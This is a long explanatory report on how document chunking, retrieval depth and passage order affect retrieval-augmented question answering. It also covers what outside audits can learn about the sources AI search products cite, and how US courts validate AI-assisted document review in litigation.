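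The 512-token limit on prompts probably explains a good part of the fall. The answering model was FLAN-T5-base, a small model Google released in 2022, and the program cut off any text past the limit. The question came after the passages, so some prompts may have lost the question. The individual runs fit this explanation better than gradual distraction. With five chunks, F1 was 0.242 at 120 tokens per chunk but 0.524 at 140, although the answer was in the prompt about equally often (82% and 80%). If distraction were the cause, longer chunks should not have more than doubled F1. The study is good evidence that chunking can destroy answers, but weak evidence that five chunks are too many for a modern model.

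### Overlap and the choice of chunking method

Overlap between chunks is an obvious remedy for a bad boundary. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested overlap on short factual questions about Wikipedia. They also varied the chunking method, the chunk size (from 50 to 500 tokens) and the total amount of retrieved text. They added chunks in rank order up to a token limit instead of fixing k, so systems with large chunks did not get more text than systems with small ones.

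Overlapping chunks by up to 20% changed the share of answers that exactly matched the reference by no more than 0.1 percentage points, while a 20% overlap increased the number of chunks by a quarter. By the same arithmetic, the 50% overlap in OpenAI's default settings doubles the number of chunks, though the researchers did not test that much overlap. The small effect may be due to the type of question they used. The answer to a short factual question usually sits in one sentence, whereas overlap should help most when a rule and its exception lie on either side of a chunk boundary.

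Chunks that kept sentences whole did better than chunks cut at a fixed number of tokens. Grouping sentences by meaning, which takes more computation, did not improve results further until the retrieved text exceeded about 5,000 tokens.

Exact matches also varied with the amount of text, peaking at about 2,500 tokens. A looser score based on similarity of meaning was stable up to that point and 4% to 5% lower at 10,000 tokens. The model declined to answer about 30% of questions with 500 tokens and 11% with 10,000. The answering model, Ministral 8B, is small, but the text fit in its prompt. Its scores fell less than those in Muthyam's runs, and the decline started at about five times the length.

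*Adaptive Chunking* (de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers' software cuts each document in several ways, scores the results and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scores reflect, for example, whether tables and paragraphs stay whole and whether pronouns stay with the names they refer to. The researchers compared this method with two common defaults, one chunk per page and a standard splitter from the LangChain programming library. They used 33 legal, technical and social-science documents and kept the search method, prompt, answering model (GPT-4.1) and retrieval depth (ten chunks) the same.

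With adaptive chunking, GPT-4.1 answered 65 of 99 questions. With either default, the LangChain splitter or splitting by page, it answered 49 and replied that it didn't know the answer to the rest. Its answers had an average correctness of 78% with adaptive chunking, 70% with the LangChain splitter and 73% with pages. Multiplying the number of answers by their average correctness gives the equivalent of about 51, 34 and 36 fully correct answers, respectively. Average chunk sizes were similar, so the model did not simply receive more text.

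It is less clear that adapting to each document caused the gain. The software also merged fragments of under 100 tokens into their neighbours and split oversized chunks again, but the researchers did not apply this clean-up to the two default methods. For 48% of the documents, the winning method was one chunk per page with the clean-up. The researchers did not test cleaned-up page chunks alone, which might have done nearly as well. GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the scores may favour its own phrasing.

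Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, found little advantage in elaborate chunking methods. They compared eight methods on two collections with three embedding models, and no method was best in every setting. Adding the document's title to every chunk took little computation and did well in most settings, so it is a sensible first remedy when chunks lose their headings.

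The choice of method generally mattered more as the collection grew. In one series of tests on web pages, with 10,000 documents, recall in the top 100 results was 82.7% for fixed-size chunks and 80.0% for chunks grouped by meaning. With a million documents, recall fell to 57.1% and 48.0%. A developer who picks a method using a small sample could miss most of that difference. However, the test counts any chunk from the right document as a success, so it would not detect a failure to retrieve an exception in the next chunk.

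*Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026) compared splitting at headings with fixed-size splitting on 60 company documents, with mixed results. Splitting at headings ranked the first relevant chunk higher, averaging 0.644 against 0.575 on the score used in the dialect test by Tang and colleagues (1 for first place, 1/2 for second). But fixed-size splitting did better on a measure that combines precision and recall over the top five results. Heading-based chunks were also much longer, so length could explain part of either result.

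### Deeper retrieval with newer models

Newer models can take in far more text, and in the test by Banerjee and colleagues they mostly improved with retrieval depth. The team cut 609 news articles into 256-token chunks and used questions that need two to four facts from different articles. They tested three models on 50 of these questions. In the last row of the table, the model received every article containing a needed fact, plus 20 unrelated ones.

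| Text in the prompt | Questions with all needed facts retrieved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 chunks | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 chunks | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| 50 chunks | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 200 chunks | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |
| Full articles | 100% | 82% | 68% | 80% |

With 50 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, but all three models show the same upward trend. Their accuracy was still rising at 200 chunks, or about 51,000 tokens, which is a hundred times the prompt limit in Muthyam's runs. So the drop after three chunks does not apply to these models.

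Finding every fact a question needs remains difficult. On the full set of 2,255 questions, a search that returned ten chunks found at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%. In the refund example, the rule would count as one needed fact and the exception as another.

The models also gave many right answers without the full evidence. With four chunks, GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly, though the search had found all the facts for only 14%. The model may have inferred the missing facts, remembered them from training or guessed. Accuracy can therefore make retrieval look more complete than it was.

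Retrieving more chunks made answers harder to trace to their evidence. When the researchers also asked for the supporting lines, the share of questions with a correct answer and complete citations was lower at 200 chunks than at 4 for every model. It fell from 34% to 22% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Very long prompts still reduce accuracy for many models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and the median loss in accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B, a large but older open model, lost 26.5 points. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents did not mention.

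Irrelevant text seems to cause some of this damage by itself. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy was roughly stable up to 32,000 tokens and then declined. When a search step first cut the text to 16 passages, accuracy varied less with length. The same pattern held on questions for which the search had kept all the evidence, so the longer prompts did worse even though they contained the same evidence.

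The most recent models' scores in these tests change less as the text gets longer. *GraphNIAH* (2026), which asks questions about networks of facts hidden in long texts, found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. But GPT-5.6 Luna got more than half the questions wrong even at the shortest length, so its steady scores do not mean that it used all the text well.

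### Passage order and conflicting passages

The order of the passages used to matter a great deal. Earlier research found that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the useful document was in the middle of the prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models with 20 documents per question, moving the one useful document through five positions. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points in English and at most 2.7 in the other three languages. Small models had larger gaps, up to 9.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Letting a model reason at length before answering narrowed the gap further. However, the other 19 documents were random, which made them easier to dismiss than the related but unhelpful documents that a real search returns.

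Order matters more when the passages disagree. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Swapping the order of the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 82.4% without any pages. Adding both pages left it almost unchanged, at 82.5%, when the correct page came first, but lowered it to 71.4% when the wrong page came first.

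These models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning. Larger reasoning models might do better. Li, Li and colleagues examined questions on which reasoning had helped one DeepSeek model and found that about 38% involved conflicting documents the model had failed to reconcile without reasoning.

Other evidence on order is mixed. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) estimated how much each passage contributed to the answers of two open models. When up to six passages offered different perspectives, the first accounted for about 47% of the total contribution, even after the researchers shuffled the passages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found no preference for the first passage and attributes this to its short prompts.

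Research on chunking and retrieval depth has covered differences of perspective the least. Most of these studies score answers against a single reference, and even the health questions have a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues are an exception. They measured political slant at several depths, but they set the mix of views themselves and did not vary the chunking.

On a contested question, the top-k cut can drop the only passage that gives a second view, such as the dissents in the central-bank example. Exact match and F1 cannot measure that loss because they compare each answer with a single correct one.

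## What outside audits of AI search products can see

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled the search. People who audit commercial answer engines, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results, usually can't control it. They type in a question and record the answer and its links.

Those links cover only some of the pages that matter. A page is available if the engine's search could have found it, retrieved if the search returned it, and cited if the answer links to it. An answer about the central bank that doesn't cite the dissents looks the same whether the search ranked them too low or the model received them and left them out.

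An auditor can get around part of this problem by choosing in advance the page an engine should find. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of this kind that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran on eight engines. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each engine for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The engines often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer, and some invented links or cited copies on other websites. Some publishers had blocked AI companies' crawlers, so not every miss was a search failure. The engines have changed a great deal since then, and later audits mostly start from the citations the engines give.

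### The "one in nine" figure for AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support in its sources, a figure Petrova (2026) reported on November 2 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, the researchers' software entered 55,393 trending searches into Google, each time from a fresh browser in Northern Virginia. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. About half the searches were about sports, so the sample reflects trending topics better than everyday use.

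A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, checked 98,020 claims from the overviews against the text of the pages each overview cited. This method resembles Ragas's faithfulness score.

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---:|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Cited pages support the claim in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
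| No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% behind the headlines. Human annotators checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with 98.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower. The software did not read social media or video pages, so a claim supported only on YouTube counted as unsupported. If all the unsupported claims in overviews that cited such pages were supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The software also often collected weather pages after they had changed, and only 48% of claims passed in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches. An unsupported claim can also be true, and a cited page contradicted the overview in only 2.7% of cases.

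The study measured faithfulness and did not look for omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of baby-care and pregnancy questions in which the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards. The audit can't show whether Google's search failed to retrieve pages containing those safeguards or the model left them out of its answer.

### Cited pages and search rankings

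Xu and colleagues also compared the websites each overview cited with the ordinary results for the same search. On average, 31.5% of the cited websites appeared among the first five results, 48.0% among the first ten and 70.2% anywhere on the first page. These figures count websites, so the overlap between individual pages is probably lower.

Cited websites missing from the first page scored slightly higher for credibility than those that appeared there (an average of 0.757 against 0.724, on a scale from 0 to 1). Cited pages as a whole scored higher than the full first page (0.732 against 0.611) but slightly lower than the top three results (0.736 against 0.753, on searches where both had scores). Whether overviews point people to better sources therefore depends on how far down the page those people would otherwise have read. The scale covered only about 60% of the cited pages.

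Because of this mismatch, an auditor can't reliably infer what the model received from Google's first page of results. Google may have retrieved pages ranked well below the first page, as well as first-page results that the overview doesn't cite.

### The same question on different products

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put the same 11,000 questions to several systems. The questions were real Google searches from around 2018, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The main comparison covered ordinary Google results, AI Overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. The researchers also ran the questions through Perplexity's search with a Grok model, and the results supported their main findings. They call GPT-4o-mini with search "Search GPT", but it is not the ChatGPT product. They used it through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other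 companies' software uses to reach its models.

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number that appear in either. For the 100 most-cited websites of each system, it was 68% between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 24% between GPT-4o-mini and AI Overviews, and 25% between GPT-4o-mini and ordinary results. GPT-4o-mini took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference works, compared with about 10% for each Google system. Social media and forums supplied 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary results.

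Huang and colleagues call the effect of these differences an "answer bubble", in which people who ask the same question on different systems receive different information without knowing it. They did not test whether users notice the differences or whether the differences affect what users believe.

A cited page may also contribute little to the answer. For 1,100 questions per system, the researchers split the answers into separate statements and estimated how likely each cited page was to support them. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same answer, while Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. The evidence behind an answer can therefore be less varied than its list of links. Part of the gap in scores may come from scoring each page by its best-matching passage, which favoured long pages. When the researchers instead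 averaged over all passages in a smaller sample, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1.

Search also made the answers sound more certain. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less common in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search than without it. They were 60% less common in AI Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, but Google uses a different model, so search alone may not explain the larger gap.

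Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, tested the free consumer products by hand in June and July 2026. Annotators asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google 20 mental-health questions in English, repeating each one five times. ChatGPT cited government sources most often (26.4% of its citations), Perplexity cited academic sources most often (24.3%), and Google's AI Overviews cited commercial health sites most often (25.7%). Adding "List your Sources." to the question changed the share of each source type by at most 2.1 percentage points.

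The language of the question mattered more. The team also translated three questions into six other languages, and on these ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. A few citations were plainly wrong. One answer about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic.

### Changes between runs and between days

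If an audit runs each question only once, random variation can look like a difference between products or days. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found across 14,212 queries that Google's AI answers were less stable between runs than its ordinary results. They were also more sensitive to device type and small changes in wording. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports average Jaccard similarities of 0.32 to 0.43 between the sources cited in repeated runs on the same day, about the same as between different days. Two lists of ten sources that share five would score 0.33.

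*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) proves that an audit with one run per day cannot separate random variation from real change. Daily runs reveal only the product of two probabilities, the chance that an engine is using a page on a given day and the chance that any one answer cites the page on such a day. Suppose one engine uses a page every day but cites it in half its answers, while another uses the page on a random half of days and cites it in every answer on those days. In both cases, a daily audit would find the page cited at random on about half the days.

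A second run on the same day distinguishes the two engines. Once the page has appeared, the first engine cites it again half the time, and the second always does. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of this kind, ran 100 questions through ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. Jaccard similarity was 0.304 between runs on the same occasion and 0.279 between days, so most of the apparent daily change was random variation between runs. A page's absence from a few runs is also weak evidence that an engine rarely cites it. If a page is absent from three runs, the engine could still be citing it in up to 63% of answers, at the 95% confidence level.

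Real changes in citations build up over weeks. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet service to several engines' APIs every day for 90 days. For OpenAI's model, 40% of the variation in citation counts between pages of the same website persisted from one two-week period to the next, but only 14% persisted after ten weeks. An audit done in spring may therefore describe a product's citations poorly by summer.

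### Substitutes for ChatGPT's citations

Auditors often use an API because a script can send it thousands of questions. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's API or Google's results can stand in for the ChatGPT website. The researchers ran each of 80 questions, half of them in English and half in Chinese, 20 times on the website and 20 times through the API with a comparable model. They also collected up to five pages of Google results per question. The data that ChatGPT sends to the browser listed the pages it had retrieved and cited.

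The table gives the results for GPT-5.5.

| Substitute | Share of ChatGPT's cited pages found | Share of substitute's pages that ChatGPT cited | Share of ChatGPT's cited websites found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google results | 6.4% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Pages cited by the API | 13.0% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| All pages listed by the API | 22.5% | 7.1% | 38.1% |
| Google and all API pages | 26.2% | 5.7% | 48.7% |

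With the older GPT-5.3, Google and the API together found 28.3% of the cited pages and 50.3% of the cited websites. Some of the mismatch comes from randomness in ChatGPT. About 45% of all the pages GPT-5.5 retrieved over 20 runs of a question appeared in only one run, so even a second batch of ChatGPT runs would miss some cited pages. The cited pages also include supporting pages attached to a citation, which users may not see listed separately.

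Nearly three quarters of the pages ChatGPT cited were in neither of these substitutes, so a page's absence from them is weak evidence that ChatGPT doesn't cite it. A page's presence is also weak evidence that ChatGPT does cite it, since ChatGPT cited fewer than a quarter of the pages the API cited. An auditor also can't treat the matching pages as representative of the rest, because they are the ones that different searches tend to agree on, and the missing pages may differ in date, language or point of view.

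Comparing cited websites instead of cited pages shows more overlap between ChatGPT and the API, but it can hide important omissions. For example, a central bank may publish its policy statement and its dissents on the same website. If ChatGPT cites only the statement and the API cites only the dissents, their citations still count as a full match.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found even less overlap between an API and a chat product. Of the pages that either cited on one set of prompts, the chat product cited 72% and the API cited 31%, so the two shared only about 3%. API audits are still good evidence about the API itself, which many companies use to build their own products. The GPT-4o-mini results from Huang and colleagues and the 90-day results from Chen and Koudas are evidence about the API, and neither should be treated as evidence about the ChatGPT website.

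### Pages retrieved but not cited

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a better view of retrieval in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* by asking users to donate their chat histories. The logs covered 171,264 conversations from 613 users and included search results as well as citations. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%, so someone who saw only Grok's citations would miss about 98% of the pages it retrieved.

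Some of the uncited pages probably shaped the answers. Amani and colleagues used language models to check each claim against the cited pages and then against the other search results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages the answer didn't cite, depending on the system and on whether the data came from donated chats or the team's own API tests. The models may have learned some of these facts in training, so a match doesn't prove where a claim came from. Still, some of the unsupported claims in AI Overviews could be based on pages that Google retrieved but didn't cite.

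The traffic that Jiang and colleagues recorded also included the rewritten queries. GPT-5.5 never searched for the user's exact words. In about 70% of runs with Chinese questions, it searched only in English, which probably kept many Chinese pages out of the results.

This access depends on what a company happens to send to the browser, and the data can mislead. In the products Mehri and colleagues examined, some lists that appeared to show retrieved pages behaved like citation lists that the engine had produced along with the answer.

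### Pages the search never returned

Most of the selection seems to happen in the search. Chen and Koudas sent their questions through the APIs again and recorded the search results. OpenAI's model cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while properties of the pages, such as their length and how closely their text matched the questions, explained 2.8%.

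An outsider can list the pages that exist on a single website, but has no similar list for everything an engine can search. Chen and Koudas used internet providers' sitemaps, which list a site's pages, to find 5,262 pages that no answer had cited. They found that the 4,513 cited pages matched the questions much more closely. The comparison does not show which of the uncited pages the search had returned, or whether any contained something the answers lacked.

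An auditor who finds a relevant page missing from the citations can't easily tell whether it would have changed the answer. The auditor could paste the page into the chat and ask again, but this draws the model's attention to it in a way that an ordinary search result would not. Finding out means adding the page to the original retrieved set and rerunning the question, which usually requires the operator's access or records.

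## Court-approved protocols for checking document searches

A party to an American lawsuit can't see the documents that its opponent's search left out, much as an outside auditor can't see the pages an answer engine missed. But the two sides can agree on a validation protocol, which sets out how to check the excluded documents, and a judge can make it binding in a court order.

### Why litigants had to check their searches

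A party to a federal lawsuit can ask its opponent for documents on a given subject. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who responds must certify that the response follows a reasonable inquiry. Rule 26(b) limits the work to what is proportional to the case, given the cost, the money at stake and the likely benefit. Neither rule defines how much of the relevant material a search must find. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, adds that federal courts have seldom explained what counts as a successful search. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

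At first, lawyers searched large email collections for keywords and read only the matches. A 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron had already shown that this method could miss most of the relevant documents. Lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about an accident on the San Francisco area's rail system, and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack point out that people often mistake such high precision for high recall.

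By 2008, federal judges were criticising lawyers who had not tested their keywords. Technology-assisted review raised a similar concern, because neither side could read the rules the software used to reject a document.

### How a review runs

A technology-assisted review usually has seven steps.

1. The parties choose the custodians, meaning the employees whose files the producing party will collect, along with the computer systems and dates. Software removes duplicates and sometimes keeps only the last email in a chain if it contains the earlier ones.
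2. The producing party may filter the collection with keywords. Anything that matches no keyword leaves the review here.
3. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from the labels. In older systems, training ends before the software scores the whole collection. Newer ones keep learning as reviewers label the top-ranked documents. With generative AI, lawyers can instead write out the criteria for relevance and use no training set at all.
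4. The producing party sets a cutoff, and the documents below it join the excluded pool.
5. Lawyers usually read the documents above the cutoff. They remove irrelevant ones and those protected by privilege, such as confidential legal advice.
6. Lawyers label random samples to estimate what the review missed.
7. The producing party hands over the relevant documents that are not privileged.

The order can vary, and some protocols require a sample of the excluded pool before the lawyers begin the final reading.

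For an elusion test, the producing party or its software vendor draws a random sample from the excluded pool, and the party's lawyers label each document as relevant or not. If 20 of 2,000 sampled documents are relevant, the estimated elusion is 1%. The lawyers also check whether any of those 20 documents are important. If some are, the producing party may have to retrain the software or lower the cutoff, then draw a new sample.

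In recall sampling, the producing party also samples the documents that the review marked relevant and those that human reviewers rejected. It estimates how many relevant documents each group contains, then divides the number of relevant documents found by the total number of relevant documents. This counts as missed any relevant documents that the software found but a reviewer mistakenly rejected, which an elusion test leaves out.

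### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis (2012)

Five women sued the advertising company Publicis Groupe and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. In February 2012, magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved MSL's plan to search about three million emails using technology-assisted review, in what was apparently the first court opinion to accept the method. Peck (2012) explained in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* that the court did not order MSL to use the software. The plaintiffs accepted the technology in principle but objected to how MSL planned to use it.

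MSL had wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, at an expected cost of $200,000, or $5 each. Peck called that "a pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many important emails ranked lower. He said the cutoff would have to depend on the results as well as the cost.

MSL's lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection, which gave a baseline for estimating recall. They chose that size to get a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. To train the software, they added emails that matched keywords, including 4,000 from keywords the plaintiffs had proposed. They then ran up to seven rounds, checking at least 500 of the software's suggestions each time. They could stop early if the number of emails predicted to be relevant changed by less than 5% and the software suggested no new highly relevant ones.

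Before the final review, MSL had to sample another 2,399 emails, this time from those the software had excluded. Its lawyers would label them and show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email in the sample, relevant or not. The plaintiffs had five days to object. MSL could wait to begin the final review until the parties or the court had settled any objection.

The plaintiffs complained that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant emails this last sample could contain. Peck replied that setting one was premature, because a single highly relevant email might justify retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. His reasoning was sensible, since a numerical limit would treat those emails alike, but it left the plaintiffs with no result that would automatically count as a failure.

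Under the protocol, MSL's lawyers also knew that the software had rejected the emails they were labelling, which could have inclined them to agree with it. The plaintiffs' right to inspect the labels partly guarded against this. District Judge Andrew Carter upheld Peck's orders in April 2012, according to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

### In re Broiler Chicken (2018)

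Six years later, an antitrust case over broiler chickens produced a more rigorous test. Magistrate judge Jeffrey Gilbert issued the order together with Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master, an outside expert who helps to manage a case. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, divided the documents into three groups and required a random sample from each:

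- 500 documents that the review had marked relevant
- 500 documents that a human reviewer had marked not relevant
- 2,000 documents that the software had excluded and nobody had read

The producing party then mixed all 3,000 documents and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case well. The lawyer labelled each document without being told which group it came from or its earlier label. The same lawyer could have worked on the original review, so the labelling was blind but not independent of the producing party.

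The table applies the order's recall formula to invented figures. A producing party has collected a million documents and used keywords to reduce them to 200,000. The estimated number of relevant documents in each group is the group's size multiplied by the share of its sample that is relevant.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked relevant | 30,000 | 500 | 450 | 27,000 |
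| Rejected by a reviewer | 20,000 | 500 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 150,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 6,000 |

recall ≈ 27,000 / (27,000 + 2,000 + 6,000) = 77%

According to the order, an estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number alone does not determine whether the review was adequate. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what the other side already had. If many important ones remained, the producing party had to continue the review and repeat the test. If the parties couldn't agree, Grossman would decide, and either side could take that decision to the court.

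The requesting party received the recall calculation, a table listing all 3,000 documents with their groups and the expert's labels, and copies of any relevant, unprivileged documents that the review had missed. Unlike the plaintiffs in Da Silva Moore, it did not automatically get to read the irrelevant documents. Before the review began, the producing party had to name its software and vendor and describe in general terms its training method, its quality checks and the documents it would leave out.

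Gilbert also applied the blind test to reviews done entirely by people, so a party couldn't avoid it by giving up the software. In those reviews, the producing party would draw 2,500 documents from those the reviewers had rejected and 500 from those they had marked relevant.

The formula covers only documents that passed the filters, so in the example it leaves out the 800,000 documents that matched no keyword. The order assumed that the parties had already established that the filtered collection was adequate. It gave them some protection by letting either side propose extra keywords and letting the requesting party ask that a few custodians' email skip the keyword filter. But it did not require a random sample of the documents that the keywords removed.

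### Schulte v. LinkedIn (2026)

The dispute in Schulte was partly about that filter. LinkedIn Premium subscribers accused the company of monopolising professional social networking. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave them 25 keyword searches and disclosed that it would run the matching documents through Relativity aiR, which uses a language model to compare each document with written criteria and recommend whether it is relevant, with reasons and citations. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, aiR would make the final decision on relevance for 204,444 documents, without a training set, and people would check only samples from each category.

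The plaintiffs did not challenge that arrangement. They asked magistrate judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the keyword filter, to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 custodians, and to require it to disclose elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the results. Beeler denied all three requests in an order signed on June 30.

Her decision to treat aiR like earlier software rested on an existing order in the case, which required parties to disclose any use of technology-assisted review to filter out irrelevant documents. Beeler described aiR as a form of technology-assisted review, so LinkedIn had met the requirement by announcing that it would use aiR. The parties negotiated that order in 2023, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), and it did not address generative AI separately.

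This treatment makes sense for sampling, because a random sample of rejected documents can show how many are relevant whether a language model or an older program rejected them. It fits less well with the other safeguards in Da Silva Moore, where the plaintiffs could inspect the training documents and dispute the labels. LinkedIn's system had no training documents, and the closest equivalent would be the written criteria given to the model.

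Beeler's main reason for her keyword ruling was that the plaintiffs had objected to filtering in general and had not shown that any of the 25 searches was too narrow. They also hadn't raised concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the searches. Two custodians' files alone totaled about 800 gigabytes, and she found that processing everyone's would be a substantial burden. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her suggestion that evidence of narrow searches might have changed the result. She ordered the two sides to discuss the searches and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the two sides couldn't agree.

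She also relied on earlier rulings that had allowed keyword filtering before software review, including In re Biomet, a 2013 case about hip implants. That ruling is weak support for the claim that such filters miss few relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack criticise the Biomet court for concluding that the process had missed only "a comparatively modest number of documents". The keywords had captured about 60% of the relevant documents, and the later steps could only reduce that share.

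Beeler refused the error rates and elusion estimates because LinkedIn had already disclosed what the 2023 order required and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific fault in its production. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", which is investigating how an opponent searched for documents instead of the facts in dispute. A party can get it by showing a specific deficiency, but not by speculating. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the review, 204,444 documents, which Beeler held was not in itself a sign of a problem.

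An elusion estimate is among the most direct evidence that a search missed documents, but under the ruling, the requesting party must find other evidence of a deficiency before a court will order the estimate disclosed. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and looking for missing custodians or email threads. These methods can expose an obvious gap but would be less likely to reveal a document that nobody else had copied or mentioned.

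Schulte does not bind other courts. Peck, now a retired judge, and Reema Holz, his colleague at the law firm DLA Piper, describe it as the first federal ruling to accept generative AI making the final decision on relevance. Nobody contested that use, so the order is better evidence of what a court will allow when nobody objects than of what it would decide after a full argument.

### What the parties can agree in advance

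A week after Schulte, another magistrate judge in the same federal district approved an agreement that required much of what Beeler had refused to order. In James v. Cerebras Systems, the parties agreed to disclose the AI model, every prompt and the details of their validation samples. If either side changed a prompt, it had to show the other the edits within three business days. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) also reports that elusion was expected to stay at or below 3%.

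That limit is a poor test by itself. In the Broiler Chicken example, 80 of the 2,000 documents from the pool the software excluded were relevant, so elusion was 4% and the review would fail even though its recall was 77%. When relevant documents are rare, a search that found none of them would pass.

Cerebras also shows how many choices go into a protocol. The parties in these cases negotiated or argued over seven main terms.

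- Scope determines whose files the producing party collects. The Da Silva Moore plaintiffs wanted the emails of seven men to compare their jobs with the women's, but Peck left those emails out of the first phase. No sample of the collected emails could show what was in them.
- Filters remove documents before review. In Broiler Chicken, the plaintiffs agreed to list the senders of industry newsletters that the other side could exclude. The Cerebras protocol requires a list of file types that the AI will skip, such as images and poor scans, and a plan for reviewing them another way.
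- The definition of relevance starts with the requests for documents. Lawyers can still apply those requests differently, so the Da Silva Moore protocol let the plaintiffs challenge individual labels, with Peck available to settle disputes.
- Sample sizes depend on the precision the parties want. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), the law firm Sidley reports, the plaintiffs proposed a margin of two points at 98% confidence and the defendants five points at 95%. By the standard formula, that is a choice between about 3,400 documents and 385.
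- The labellers may be senior lawyers, as in the training for Da Silva Moore, or an expert working blind, as in Broiler Chicken.
- Disclosure can range from the name of the software to the prompts, the labels and the sampled documents themselves.
- Remedies determine who decides whether the result is good enough and whether the producing party must search again.

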